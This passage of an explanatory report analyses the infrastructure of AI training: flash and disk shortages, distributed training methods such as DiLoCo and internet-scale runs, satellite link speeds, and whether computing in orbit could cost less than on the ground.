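A finished model suits flash best because its parameters no longer change. Replacing the model weekly for five years would take 260 writes. Reinforcement learning falls in between, since the chips that generate attempts need new parameters whenever training updates them. Flash full of parameters would reach 10,000 writes in 69 days if they were updated every ten minutes.

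### Disk and flash shortages in 2026

Bulk storage is also scarce. Early in 2026 the disk maker Western Digital said it had nearly sold out its production for the year. According to Patel, flash makers had added almost no capacity for several years. TrendForce reports that long-term agreements with eight customers, including three large American cloud companies, cover about half of Sandisk's storage output for fiscal 2027 and two-thirds for fiscal 2028. Sandisk expects gross margins of around 80 percent, which it can sustain only while buyers have few alternatives.

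AI developers can afford these prices. A cluster of 100,000 chips might have 12,500 servers with eight 4-terabyte flash drives each. At $200 a terabyte, the drives would cost $80 million, about 1 percent of the cluster's price. Late drives could still delay the cluster's opening, so buyers have good reason to sign long contracts. Patel also expects falling phone and computer sales to free up more flash than DRAM, because those devices use a larger share of the world's flash than of its DRAM.

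### Video, long contexts and reinforcement learning

Training on video could make storage a limit in the future, but developers can avoid most of the space that decoded video would need by keeping it compressed and decoding it as they train. A billion hours of compressed video, nearly four years of uploads to YouTube at 500 hours a minute, would take up 2.25 exabytes at 5 megabits a second. That would fill 75,000 hard drives and cost $225 million at $100 a terabyte, which is several times the usual price of disk storage. Storing all of it as decoded frames would take about 100 times as much space, or 8 million drives, and cost about half as much as a gigawatt data center. Reading the compressed archive once in 29 days takes 900 gigabytes a second, which 3,000 drives could deliver.

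The case is stronger for long contexts, because they enlarge the KV cache, a language model's stored results for earlier tokens. A model built like Llama 3.1 405B needs about half a megabyte per token, so a million-token conversation takes up 516 gigabytes, nearly twice the HBM of one Rubin processor. An H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed takes about 3.4 hours to recalculate a deleted cache, whereas reading a saved one from 32 flash drives takes 4 seconds. When users return to the same long documents, cheap storage therefore replaces scarce computing, and the chips freed from inference can be used for training. Newer models compress the cache, which reduces both the storage needed and the benefit of saving it.

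Sandisk wants to keep these caches in HBF. Ma and Patterson think HBF would wear out if the cache changed with every token, and would use it only for material that changes slowly, such as a library of code. Who is right depends on how fast data is written. At 1,000 tokens a second, a processor with eight HBF stacks would overwrite all its flash every 2.2 hours and reach 10,000 writes in two and a half years. At 10,000 tokens a second, which is realistic for reading long prompts, it would reach 10,000 writes in three months.

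In reinforcement learning, a model makes many long attempts at once. A thousand attempts of 100,000 tokens each would need 52 terabytes of cache, as much HBM as 180 Rubin processors have. Once an attempt is over, the system can delete its cache and keep the text, which is less than half a megabyte. Programming tasks also require simulated computers for the model to work on. If 100,000 of these had 10 gigabytes of storage each, they would fill 250 flash drives.

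## Whether one training run can be spread over distant machines

A training run of 10^26 FLOP needs 170 megawatts for 29 days. The undersea module off Shanghai has 2.3 megawatts, and SpaceX's AI1 satellite averages 0.12. A trained model that fits on one of these can answer requests without using the others. To train a large model, a developer would have to link dozens of modules or more than a thousand satellites, which would have to exchange data fast enough to keep the chips busy. Companies on land face the same problem when no single site can get enough power.

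### Four ways to divide the work

The simplest way to spread a training run over distant machines is to divide the data. Each site keeps a full copy of the model and trains on different text, and the sites average their gradients after every step.

Developers can also divide the model by layer, which engineers call pipeline parallelism. One site computes the first layers and sends the results to another site, which computes the rest. Gradients return along the same path. To keep both sites busy, engineers cut each batch into pieces and start a new piece before the previous one has finished. With s stages and m pieces, each stage is idle for this share of the time:

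(s − 1) ÷ (s − 1 + m)

With 16 stages and 60 pieces, that is 20 percent. Newer schedules fill most of the gap with calculations that can wait.

Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside each layer, so every chip holds part of every layer. The chips must combine their partial results before they can start the next layer. In a mixture-of-experts model, different machines can hold different experts, but most tokens must then travel between machines at nearly every layer.

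*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) gives formulas for the traffic each method causes. The table applies them to two sites that share the 10^26 FLOP run. The model has a trillion parameters in 100 layers, each 30,000 numbers wide, and trains for a million steps. Each step then takes 2.5 seconds and covers about 17 million tokens.

| Division | What crosses the link | Speed needed each way |
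|---|---|---|
| By data | Gradients for all parameters, once per step | 6.4 terabits a second |
| By layer | Results and gradients at one cut between layers | 3.2 terabits a second |
| By expert | Tokens on their way to experts, at nearly every layer | About 160 terabits a second |
| Within a layer | Partial results, at every layer | About 640 terabits a second |

The figures assume 16-bit numbers and chips that calculate while data is in transit. The expert row is for a mixture-of-experts model of the same width that sends each token to one expert.

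Developers therefore have good reason to keep expert and within-layer splits inside one building, and to split training between distant sites only by data or by layer. Splitting by layer gets easier as models grow. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) points out that doubling a model's width doubles the traffic between layers but quadruples the arithmetic, so the chips have more time for each transfer.

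### The cost of one exchange

Gradients for a trillion parameters at 2 bytes each take up 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits:

16 terabits ÷ 100 gigabits a second = 160 seconds

16 terabits ÷ 1.6 terabits a second = 10 seconds

If the chips waited for the exchange after every 2.5-second step, they would work less than 2 percent of the time on the slower link and 20 percent on the faster one. The wait grows with more sites, because each of n sites has to receive 2 × (n − 1) ÷ n times the size of the gradients, which is 2 terabytes for two sites and 3.5 terabytes for eight.

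If the sites exchanged data only once every 500 steps, the average speed needed would fall 500-fold:

6.4 terabits ÷ 500 = 12.8 gigabits a second

The copies of the model drift apart in the meantime. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a way to handle this problem called DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training.

### How DiLoCo works

DiLoCo has an inner loop, which runs separately at each site, and an outer loop, which combines the results:

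1. Every site starts from the same copy of the model and has its own share of the training text.
2. Each site trains alone for a fixed number of ordinary steps, such as 500. These are the inner updates.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the starting ones. The difference is called the outer gradient.
4. The sites average their outer gradients.
5. An outer update rule applies the average to the starting copy as if it were an ordinary gradient. The rule has momentum, so it moves a parameter further when earlier rounds pushed it the same way.
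6. Every site receives the new copy, and the next round begins.

Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00, and after 500 steps it is 0.90 at one site and 0.94 at the other. The outer gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08, so simple averaging would set the parameter to 0.92. If earlier rounds also lowered the parameter, momentum takes it somewhat below 0.92. In the DiLoCo experiments, using momentum produced much better models than simple averaging.

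DiLoCo lowers the average traffic, but the whole model still has to cross the link at once. If the chips stopped for 160 seconds after every 500 steps, they would be idle 11 percent of the time. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, avoids the pause by dividing the model into fragments and sending them at different steps while the chips continue training. Each site receives the combined fragment a few steps late, which does little harm if the delay is short.

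Compression reduces the traffic further. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026) cut outer gradients from 16 bits per number to 4, and the model's loss rose by 0.09 percent. At 2 bits it rose by 32 percent, so 4 bits seems close to the limit for simple rounding. In the trillion-parameter example, using 4-bit numbers and exchanging them every 500 steps would reduce the required bandwidth to 3.2 gigabits a second.

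### Google's tests between regions

Decoupled DiLoCo also lets sites train without waiting for one another. A central program running on ordinary processors collects fragments from the sites that are ready and gives more weight to fragments from sites that have processed more text. If a site fails, the others continue, and the failed site later copies the current model from a neighbor.

Google trained a model with 12 billion parameters on eight groups of chips spread over four regions of the United States. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026), the links ran at 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which existing connections between data centers can supply. The run was about as fast as one with all the chips in one data center, and more than 20 times faster than conventional training over the same links. The team calls the comparison with conventional training somewhat contrived, because a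 company planning a large conventional run would reserve much more bandwidth.

Google has published quality scores for smaller models but not for the 12-billion-parameter one. Eight groups shared the training of each smaller model and exchanged each fragment every 24 steps, far more often than every 500. With 9 billion parameters, the DiLoCo model averaged 68.0 on text tests and 55.3 on image tests, compared with 67.8 and 56.2 for the conventionally trained model.

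Epoch AI is less optimistic, citing earlier research in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the training compute. Google's scores suggest a smaller loss. Its conventional 9-billion-parameter model used about 3.5 times as much compute as the 5-billion version and scored 5.3 points higher on text and 6.9 higher on images. On that trend, losing a third of the compute would lower scores by about two points on each kind of test. The 9-billion DiLoCo model scored only 0.9 points lower than the conventional one on images and no lower on text, though the 5-billion version scored about two points lower on images.

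The more sites there are, the harder it is to combine their updates. The outer gradients of different sites point in nearly perpendicular directions, so averaging 16 of them shrinks the result to about a quarter of its proper length. Google's team now averages the lengths and directions separately. This raised the image score of a 2-billion-parameter model trained by 16 groups from 28.2 to 33.6, but the same model trained by eight groups scored 37.6. The team expects larger models and more training text to reduce the gap.

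### Runs over the internet

Several smaller organizations train models on computers that different people or companies own, connected by the public internet.

| Run | Model and training text | Machines and links | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect | 10 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | Internet; 38 minutes of training, then 7 of exchange | Similar to another model trained with as much compute |
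| Consilience 40B, Nous Research | 40 billion parameters | Internet | Proved that training worked at this size |
| Covenant-72B, Covenant AI | 72 billion parameters, 1.1 trillion tokens | About 20 participants at a time, with eight B200 chips each | 67.1 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge |
| Orion-100B, Macrocosmos | 100 billion parameters, 1.1 billion tokens | 48 single A100 chips in five US data centers; about 0.9 gigabits a second up, 1.3 down | About 65 percent of the speed in one data center |

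Covenant-72B, announced in March 2026, appears to be the largest completed run with published results. It took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. *ImportAI 449* (2026) says the model would have been pleasing to use in 2023 or 2024. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) compares its score with that of Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. The article also counts more than 70 participants, probably because people joined and left during the run.

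Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* treats Consilience mainly as a technical trial and says the organization is now turning from proving the method to building better models.

Orion-100B is the most technically interesting of the four runs because it divides the model by layer. In the other three, every participant needed enough memory for the whole model. Macrocosmos split its model into 16 stages, each on one chip, and ran three copies. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that compression cut each transfer between stages from 140.6 megabytes to 2.2. At the median upload speed, this reduces the transfer time from 1.3 seconds to 0.02. The three copies used a DiLoCo-style method, synchronizing after about ten steps.

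Macrocosmos stopped the run after two days to save money, so the run shows that the system works but gives little evidence of how good a fully trained model would be. A common rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens per parameter, or 2 trillion tokens for this model. At Orion's 9,000 tokens a second, that would take seven years. Macrocosmos would need far more chips to finish sooner, and Cruz argues that using cheap, scattered chips makes this affordable.

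Epoch AI thinks much larger training runs over the internet are technically feasible but doubts that their organizers can gather enough chips. The largest active network it found in December 2025 had about 1/300 of the training speed of a leading data center. The compute used in such runs had grown 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest conventional runs. At those rates, internet runs would catch up in five and a half years. Their growth also matters for regulation, because governments can monitor a few large data centers more easily than thousands of small contributors.

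### Companies with their own fiber

Large companies have an easier task. According to Epoch AI, Microsoft, Google and others are linking gigawatt-scale data centers, which would let a company split a 10-gigawatt run among ten sites instead of finding all the power in one place. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta alone could train at about 3 × 10^20 operations a second, which would finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in four days.

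A company that owns the fiber may not need DiLoCo. If ten sites exchanged gradients for the trillion-parameter model at every step, each would need about 11.5 terabits a second in each direction, and a single pair of long-distance fibers can carry about 20 terabits a second. Faster chips would shorten each step and increase the bandwidth needed, but the company could add fibers. DiLoCo would still help the company use spare chips at sites with slower connections, or chips of different generations. In one Google test, groups of TPUs from two generations, running at different speeds, matched the quality of a run in which every group waited for the slowest.

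### Link speeds on the ground and in orbit

| Link | Speed each way | Time to send 2 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 72 chips in an Nvidia scale-up domain, together | About 65 terabytes a second | 0.03 seconds |
| Google's target for links between satellites | About 10 terabits a second | 1.6 seconds |
| Google's laser test on a laboratory bench | 800 gigabits a second | 20 seconds |
| Commercial satellite lasers | 1 to 100 gigabits a second | 160 seconds to 4.4 hours |
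| Google's links between US regions | 2 to 5 gigabits a second | 53 minutes to 2.2 hours |
| Home internet upload | 60 megabits a second | 3 days |

Reports of Google's bench test often give 1.6 terabits a second, which adds the two directions together.

Google's satellites would need stronger signals than today's satellite lasers deliver. The fast transceivers in data centers need hundreds of microwatts of received light, while long-range satellite links typically work with about 1 microwatt. Over long distances, received power falls with the square of the distance, so satellites flying at a tenth of the distance from each other receive a hundred times as much light.

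Short distances also allow several beams to run in parallel. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate that a 10-centimeter opening could hold four beams at a distance of 1.25 kilometers, or 16 at 320 meters. Neighboring satellites in their formation would be 100 to 200 meters apart, close enough for 16 beams. Sixteen beams as fast as the one in the bench test would carry 12.8 terabits a second, enough to reach the target. Google has not yet demonstrated this between moving satellites.

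Distance causes delay as well. In *Space AI Infrastructure*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compare satellites spread evenly around an orbit, about 4,900 kilometers apart, with a tight formation. A signal takes at least 16.4 milliseconds to reach the next satellite in the spread-out ring, but only 6.7 microseconds to cross 2 kilometers in the tight formation. The longer delay also affects a trained model that is too big for one satellite. With one such hop for every token, a user would get at most 61 tokens a second. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend tight formations for orbital data centers, though their case study covers only inference, not training.

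### How far a single cluster can grow

Moving data also limits training inside one data center. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modeled three-month runs on H100s. They found that chips would fall below 80 percent of the efficiency of a single chip working alone once a run exceeded about 2 × 10^28 FLOP for an ordinary model, or 7 × 10^28 for a mixture of experts. Beyond that, a larger cluster gives each chip a smaller piece of every matrix, so the chip spends more of its time sending and receiving data.

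Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also calculate the minimum time for each step. Each layer in their model has two matrix multiplications, which the chips must do once in the forward pass and again in the backward pass. With 100 layers and an unavoidable delay of 9 microseconds each time:

4 × 100 × 9 microseconds = 3.6 milliseconds

Three months is enough time for about 2 billion such steps, which limits a run to roughly 2 × 10^31 FLOP. If each of those operations also had to wait for a signal to cross 4,900 kilometers, a step would take at least 6.6 seconds, longer than the 2.5 seconds in the example above. In a tight formation, the minimum would rise only to about 6 milliseconds.

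Both limits depend heavily on batch size, since larger batches mean fewer steps. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the largest useful batch grows slowly as models improve. Under a rule from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which they consider rather optimistic, the efficiency limit rises from 2 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^33 FLOP. The difference shows how uncertain the estimate is.

Developments since 2024 have made the limit less pressing. The model assumed fast links among groups of eight chips, and Nvidia now links 72. Extending such links to the whole cluster would raise the efficiency limit from 2 × 10^28 to 4 × 10^29 FLOP. The limit for today's hardware is probably between the two, although faster chips also need more data. Training runs have also stayed smaller than the trend suggested. Grok 4 used about a fortieth of 2 × 10^28 FLOP, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than a two-hundredth.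 Cost may limit training before bandwidth does, since a run of 10^30 FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

DiLoCo needs less bandwidth between groups of chips because the groups exchange data less often. It does not shorten the minimum time each training step takes, and each group must still finish one step before starting the next.

### Why reinforcement learning travels better

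In reinforcement learning, different machines can generate attempts at a task without communicating with one another. They send back text, which is much smaller than gradients. A thousand attempts of 100,000 tokens each take up about 0.4 gigabytes, which a 1-gigabit-per-second link can send in about three seconds.

The new parameters are the larger load, but they travel only from the training site to the generating sites. For a trillion-parameter model with an update every ten minutes:

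16 terabits ÷ 600 seconds = 27 gigabits a second

The generating machines can also use a slightly outdated model, often two to five updates behind, so they can keep working while the new parameters arrive.

Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-2 by improving an existing 32-billion-parameter model with attempts generated on more than 800 machines across the internet. Generating the attempts took four times as much compute as the training, so most of the work could be done on distant machines. But Prime Intellect trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in one place, so even a company that specializes in distributed training may find a single cluster more convenient.

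Generation also needs far less memory than training. One satellite carrying a rack of Nvidia's Rubin chips could generate attempts from a trillion-parameter model by itself, but training the model would take at least four such satellites.

### What could run in orbit

Inference and the generation stage of reinforcement learning could run on separate satellites if each can hold the model and receive updates quickly enough. A ground link of 1 gigabit a second would take 4.4 hours to deliver a trillion-parameter model, which is fast enough for a model that is updated weekly but too slow for reinforcement learning with updates every ten minutes. A 32-billion-parameter model would take under nine minutes.

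Pretraining would need tight formations like Google's. If each satellite had the average power of an AI1, it could run about 70 H100s, and 15 satellites would hold one copy of the trillion-parameter model with its training data in memory. A cluster of 81 would then have five copies. Each satellite would exchange gradients for a fifteenth of the model at every step:

2 terabytes ÷ 15 × 1.6 = 0.21 terabytes every 2.5 seconds, or about 0.7 terabits a second

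The link Google tested on the bench could carry data just fast enough for this. Newer chips would finish each step sooner and so need several terabits a second, which helps explain the target of 10 terabits a second.

The full run would take about 18 clusters, which could use DiLoCo to exchange updates with each other. With 4-bit numbers, each cluster would need about 126 gigabits a second to exchange each fragment every 24 steps, as in Google's tests, or 6 gigabits a second to do so every 500 steps. Commercial satellite lasers already come close to the higher rate and easily exceed the lower one. Splitting the run this way would reduce the model's quality somewhat. If the loss that Epoch AI cites for eight sites kept growing at the same rate, 18 clusters would need about 1.8 times as much compute for the same result. Training on 1,400 separate satellites would take about four times as much,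 even if each could hold the whole model.

DiLoCo would also help with hardware failures, which radiation could raise to about 40 an hour for 100,000 chips. In the closest case that Douillard and colleagues simulated, with 34 failures an hour, conventional training that can drop failed chips and continue did useful work 80 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for eight DiLoCo groups. Their simulation does not cover silent errors.

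A company could best test whether 18 satellite clusters would produce as good a model as one data center by training the same model twice on the ground, once in a single place and once across 16 or more distant groups. Google's two prototype satellites cannot test this. Google's largest published comparison of this kind used about 3 × 10^22 FLOP and eight groups. If the two models were equally good at 10^25 FLOP or more, pretraining across many sites, or many satellite clusters, would be much more credible.

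## Whether orbit can cost less than the ground

In May 2026 Forethought estimated that computing in orbit would cost about as much as computing on land once rockets could lift cargo for around $100 a kilogram. It put the launch price then at about $1,500 a kilogram. Other analysts expect orbit to remain more expensive for another decade or longer. Analysts disagree about how far launch prices will fall, how much the satellites will weigh, and how long chips will last when nobody can repair them.

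### Forethought's estimate

Forethought priced one gigawatt of compute for five years in three versions on the ground and three in orbit. Each includes $25.6 billion for AI hardware, which looks low. Dylan Patel's figure for a complete gigawatt data center is $50 billion. Roughly $10 billion of that would pay for the building and its power and cooling equipment, leaving about $40 billion for hardware. The table gives Forethought's totals, and those totals recalculated with more expensive hardware, in billions of dollars.

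| Version | Hardware at $25.6 billion | Hardware at $40 billion | Hardware at $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground, on the grid | 37.6 | 52.0 | 62.0 |
| Ground, own solar with gas backup | 36.8 | 51.2 | 61.2 |
| Ground, own solar with batteries only | 42.5 | 56.9 | 66.9 |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kilogram | 48.2 | 62.6 | 72.6 |
| Orbit, launch at $100 per kilogram | 35.0 | 49.4 | 59.4 |
| Orbit, launch at $50 per kilogram | 30.3 | 44.7 | 54.7 |

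At a launch price of $100 per kilogram, orbit saves $2.6 billion compared with a site on the grid, but only $1.8 billion compared with one powered by solar and gas. More expensive hardware adds the same amount to the cost of every option, so the saving over the grid site stays at $2.6 billion but drops from 7 percent of that site's total cost to 4 percent. At $50 per kilogram, the more expensive hardware reduces the saving from 19 percent to 12 percent.

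The same effect can make orbit look better than it is. Futurum Group's *Terrestrial Data Centers Are Getting Expensive Enough to Make Space Cheap* (2026) reports an estimate that orbit costs about $75 per watt before chips, against $17 on the ground, and expects hardware to approach $100 per watt. With hardware at Forethought's price, and then at $100:

(75 + 25.6) ÷ (17 + 25.6) = 2.4 times the cost of the ground

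(75 + 100) ÷ (17 + 100) = 1.5 times

Orbit's disadvantage seems to shrink, but the buyer still pays $58 billion more for each gigawatt.

Forethought also spreads the cost of buildings and power plants on the ground over 20 years, but the cost of everything in orbit over only five, the life of a Starlink satellite. A reader commenting on Forethought's model objected that radiators hardly wear out. A modular station like Starcloud's could keep its radiators and receive new chips from servicing vehicles. Keeping solar panels longer would help less, since Forethought assumes that cheap silicon cells lose 8 percent of their output a year in orbit, which would leave them at 43 percent of their original output after ten years.

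### Lighter satellites as well as cheaper rockets

The three orbital versions differ in more than the launch price. Forethought assumes that the servers in the $100 version weigh 17 percent less than those on the ground, and that those in the $50 version weigh 54 percent less. In its cautious $250 version, the radiators shed 175 watts per kilogram and make up about 13 percent of the total weight, which implies:

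1 gigawatt ÷ 175 watts per kilogram ÷ 0.13 = about 44,000 metric tons

Launching that weight for $100 a kilogram instead of $250 would save $6.6 billion, or $9.1 billion with the extra equipment Forethought adds to cover failures. The total would fall from $48.2 billion to about $39 billion, still slightly more than the grid. In this model, the satellites would also have to be lighter for orbit to cost less.

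SpaceX's target for its AI1 satellite is 70 kilowatts per ton at peak power, or 56 at average power. A gigawatt of these satellites would weigh only 14,000 to 18,000 tons. That would reduce the cost of the $250 version to $38 or $39 billion, and the cheaper rocket would lower it by about as much. SpaceX hasn't flown an AI1 yet, and lighter parts may cost more to make.

### Why other models disagree

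According to *The $200/kg Threshold*, Google's revised Suncatcher paper of June 2026 suggests that launch prices could fall below about $200 per kilogram in the mid-2030s if they keep dropping as the total weight launched grows. Google then compares only the yearly cost of launching a kilowatt of computing with the yearly cost of powering a kilowatt on the ground, and does not claim that the whole data center would be cheaper in orbit.

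The comparison depends heavily on the satellite's weight per kilowatt. Grid power at 9 to 9.5 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $790 to $830 per kilowatt each year. At $200 per kilogram, spread over five years, launch would cost $570 to $710 per kilowatt each year for AI1 and about $1,760 for Forethought's heavy version. These launch figures don't include the cost of the satellite itself.

Bain & Company, a consulting firm, reaches conclusions close to Forethought's. Bain assumes that chips cost the same in orbit as on the ground and last five years. It estimates that a 100-megawatt system would cost about 50 percent more per kilowatt in orbit today, but that orbit could become cheaper by the mid-2030s if launch prices fell to between $50 and $100 per kilogram.

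Bain starts from a current launch cost of about $600 per kilogram, while Forethought uses $1,500. The lower figure may be what SpaceX spends on a launch, and the higher one what it charges. If so, both are useful, because SpaceX can launch its own satellites at cost, while Google or Starcloud would also have to pay SpaceX's profit margin.

One of Bain's claims is doubtful. It says that launching 100 megawatts at today's cost would take more money than the compute hardware. But it also says that a gigawatt would need about 1,000 flights of the Falcon 9, SpaceX's current main rocket, which carries up to 23 tons:

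100 flights × 23 tons × $600 per kilogram = $1.4 billion

That is more than an ordinary 100-megawatt building costs, but only about half of what Forethought budgets for the hardware.

BCG, another consulting firm, is much more pessimistic. It estimates that a megawatt in orbit costs $660 million to $750 million over 20 years, against $230 million to $300 million on the ground. Launch makes up about a fifth of the orbital total, so even with free launches, orbit would cost about twice as much as the ground.

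Most of BCG's result comes from the cost of chips. They account for about half of the cost in orbit, or at least $330 million per megawatt, more than BCG's total for a data center on the ground. BCG must therefore assume that an operator in orbit buys more chips, pays more for them, or both. It stresses that a fault can force the operator to retire a whole satellite, so failures may account for much of the difference.

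If launch costs fall by 67 percent, to about $500 per kilogram, and satellites weigh half as much, BCG estimates that orbit would cost 1.8 times as much as the ground with a satellite failure rate of 30 percent, and 1.5 times as much with a rate of 10 percent. In its most favorable case, with the full savings from a reusable Starship and a failure rate of 5 percent, orbit costs 1.1 times as much. This is fairly close to Forethought's result at $100 per kilogram, so BCG's headline forecast is more pessimistic largely because BCG expects slower progress.

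### How reuse lowers the launch price

Starship has two parts, a booster called Super Heavy and an upper stage, the ship, which carries the cargo to orbit. Forethought assumes that they cost $60 million and $30 million to build. The cost of one flight is each part's price divided by the number of times it flies, plus fuel and other operating costs. If both parts fly ten times:

$60 million ÷ 10 + $30 million ÷ 10 + $5 million = $14 million

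$14 million ÷ 150 tons = $93 per kilogram

| Flights per booster | Flights per ship | Cost of a flight | Cargo | Cost per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $95 million | 200 tons | $475 |
| 10 | 1 | $41 million | 180 tons | $228 |
| 10 | 10 | $14 million | 150 tons | $93 |
| 25 | 25 | $7.6 million | 150 tons | $51 |
| 100 | 100 | $2.9 million | 150 tons | $19 |

A ship that does not return can carry more because it needs no fuel for landing. The later rows also assume that operations get cheaper with practice. Fuel and ground work keep the cost from falling below about $13 per kilogram.

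Reusing only the booster brings the cost down to about $230, which is still far too expensive for orbit to compete in Forethought's cautious version, so the ship has to be reused as well. The closest precedent is the Falcon 9 booster. Forethought says one has been reused a record 33 times and that about 15 reuses is typical. But that booster never reaches orbit, so it comes back much more slowly than a Starship ship, whose underside heats to more than 1,400°C. Musk has called a reusable heat shield the biggest remaining problem.

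The current Starship, version 3, also carries less than Forethought assumes. Gene (2026), in *Elon Musk is already planning a bigger Starship*, reports that SpaceX expects it to carry about 100 tons, and version 4 possibly 200. At 100 tons, launches would cost $140 per kilogram if each booster and ship flew ten times, and each would need to fly about 18 times to reach $100.

These figures are costs, and SpaceX decides how much of any saving to pass on to customers. Forethought expects SpaceX to be the only company with cheap heavy launches for several years. Blue Origin's New Glenn carries 45 tons and has no reusable upper stage, and China's Long March 9 should first fly between 2030 and 2033.

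### Flight 15

On November 14, 2026, SpaceX caught a ship returning from orbit for the first time, an important step toward making the ship reusable. Starship's 15th flight had lifted off from Texas the day before and released 26 Starlink satellites. The ship spent about 22 hours in space and circled Earth 14 times, according to Greenwood (2026), in *What Elon Musk’s SpaceX Starship Catch Means for Moon Missions*. The ship then descended to the launch tower, where two mechanical arms closed around it.

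SpaceX had hoped to catch the booster too, but the booster's engines stopped too early on the way back, and it came down in the Gulf of Mexico after a low-fuel alarm. SpaceX has caught three earlier boosters and flown two boosters a second time, but it has lost all four boosters it has flown of the current version, version 3.

SpaceX has never reflown a ship. Wall (2026) notes in *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?* that the company has yet to refly either the ship or its booster quickly. Gene's article says the ship from Flight 15 could fly again within weeks. Engineers first have to inspect its heat shield and engines, and the repairs they find necessary will be the best evidence so far of what reuse costs. If a ship needs months of work after each flight, Forethought's $5 million figure for operations is far too low.

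SpaceX has not launched another Starship since, and plans the next flight for December 16 at the earliest. Flight 15 carried about 44 tons, less than half of version 3's expected capacity. If neither stage ever flew again, that flight would have cost about $2,200 per kilogram, based on Forethought's figures for building costs. Starship is therefore still far above $100 per kilogram, although most of the remaining reduction would come from repeating what SpaceX has now done once.

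### Chips that nobody can repair

On the ground, a technician can replace a failed processor. In orbit, the chip stays dead, and the solar panels and radiators that served it may go to waste. Forethought bases its estimate of this loss on Meta's H100 cluster, whose 419 failures in 54 days equal about 17 a year for every 100 chips. It uses 9 percent a year, which is reasonable if about half of those failures would have permanently disabled a chip. After five years:

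0.91^5 = 62 percent of the chips still work

The other 38 percent are dead, and Forethought therefore adds 38 percent to the cost of launch and all equipment other than chips. But most of those chips work for several years before they fail. Halfway through each of the five years, the working share is 95, 87, 79, 72 and 65 percent, which averages 80 percent. The satellites lose only 20 percent of their potential output over the five years, and an operator could make up for it with 25 percent more equipment:

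1 ÷ 0.80 = 1.25

If the penalty were 25 percent instead of 38, the $100 version would cost about $0.9 billion less, and its cost advantage over the grid would grow to $3.5 billion.

Forethought leaves out something that works in the other direction. It assumes that a company on the ground has to buy as many replacement chips as a company in orbit. That is fair for chips that are beyond repair. But a technician can also fix a loose connection, change a cable or send a processor back under warranty. If workers on the ground could revive every failed chip for free, only the company in orbit would need 25 percent more chips:

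0.25 × $25.6 billion = $6.4 billion

If they could revive half of them, the difference would be about $3 billion, nearly all of the corrected saving. If the hardware cost $40 billion, the difference would be close to $5 billion, and orbit would lose its advantage at $100 per kilogram.

Musk doesn't think repair is a serious problem. In his February interview, he argued that many faulty chips fail early in use, so a company can run them on the ground first and launch only the survivors, which he said are quite reliable. If testing removed half the failures, the average loss over five years would fall from 20 percent to 11 percent. The testing would be well worth doing, because a month of it uses less than 2 percent of a chip's five-year life.

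Meta's 54 days of data cannot show how quickly failures decline as chips age. Ground testing cannot reveal faults caused by launch vibration or radiation, or prevent a broken pump from shutting down a whole satellite. If every failure Meta counted were permanent in orbit, the average loss would be 35 percent.

### The cost of waiting for launch

Patel's objection that chips bound for orbit start work later also has a price. A six-month delay costs a tenth of a chip's five-year life, which for a gigawatt comes to:

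0.10 × $25.6 billion = $2.6 billion

That equals the whole saving Forethought estimates at $100 per kilogram. If the hardware cost $50 billion, the loss would be $5 billion, and only $2.3 billion of the saving would remain even at $50 per kilogram.

The loss could be more than a tenth, because a chip normally earns the most when it is new. If its rent fell by 20 percent a year, the first six months would bring in about 16 percent of its five-year income. Rents may not fall that fast while chips are as scarce as they are now.

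In some places, delay is also the best argument for orbit, because a chip that would wait six months for a grid connection loses no computing time if it spends those months on its way to space. If Musk is right that about 15 gigawatts of chips will sit idle in 2027, orbit could be worth the money for some owners even before its estimated cost falls below that of the ground. But this depends on having enough rockets ready to carry the satellites, and there almost certainly won't be enough in 2027.

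### From launches to gigawatts

According to *Fully reusable rockets* (Hilotin, 2026), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows about 145 Starship launches a year, including 25 from Boca Chica in Texas and 44 from NASA's Kennedy Space Center in Florida, which it approved in January 2026. The other 76 are from a second Florida site.

Forethought's estimate of half a gigawatt a year from these launches assumes 150 tons per flight, whereas the table uses version 3's 100 tons. The weight for BCG comes from its estimate that launching a gigawatt at $1,500 per kilogram would cost about $30 billion.

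| Satellite weight | Launches per gigawatt | Gigawatts from 145 launches |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought's cautious version, 44,000 tons per gigawatt | 440 | 0.3 |
| BCG, 20,000 tons | 200 | 0.7 |
| SpaceX's target, 14,000 to 18,000 tons | About 140 to 180 | 0.8 to 1.0 |

SpaceX has asked to raise its launches at Boca Chica from 25 to 100 a year and later to 456, according to the FAA's *SpaceX Starship Super Heavy Project at the Boca Chica Launch Site*. The agency began its environmental review in October 2026 and is taking public comments until December 7. If it approves the full request, SpaceX could launch 576 times a year from the three sites. Those flights would carry 1.3 to 4 gigawatts a year, while Patel estimates that AI companies are adding 20 to 30 gigawatts on the ground in 2026.

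Musk's plans are far larger. Wall reports a target of 10,000 Starship launches a year by 2030, more than one an hour. If each flight carried 200 tons and the satellites were as light as SpaceX hopes, a year of launches would put 110 to 140 gigawatts of satellites into orbit. SpaceX would need 69 times as many launches as the FAA now allows, and more than half of the chips that Patel estimates the world could produce at most.

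### What forecasters expect

The forecasts below use different measures. Some concern cost, and others concern how much computing companies will actually launch.

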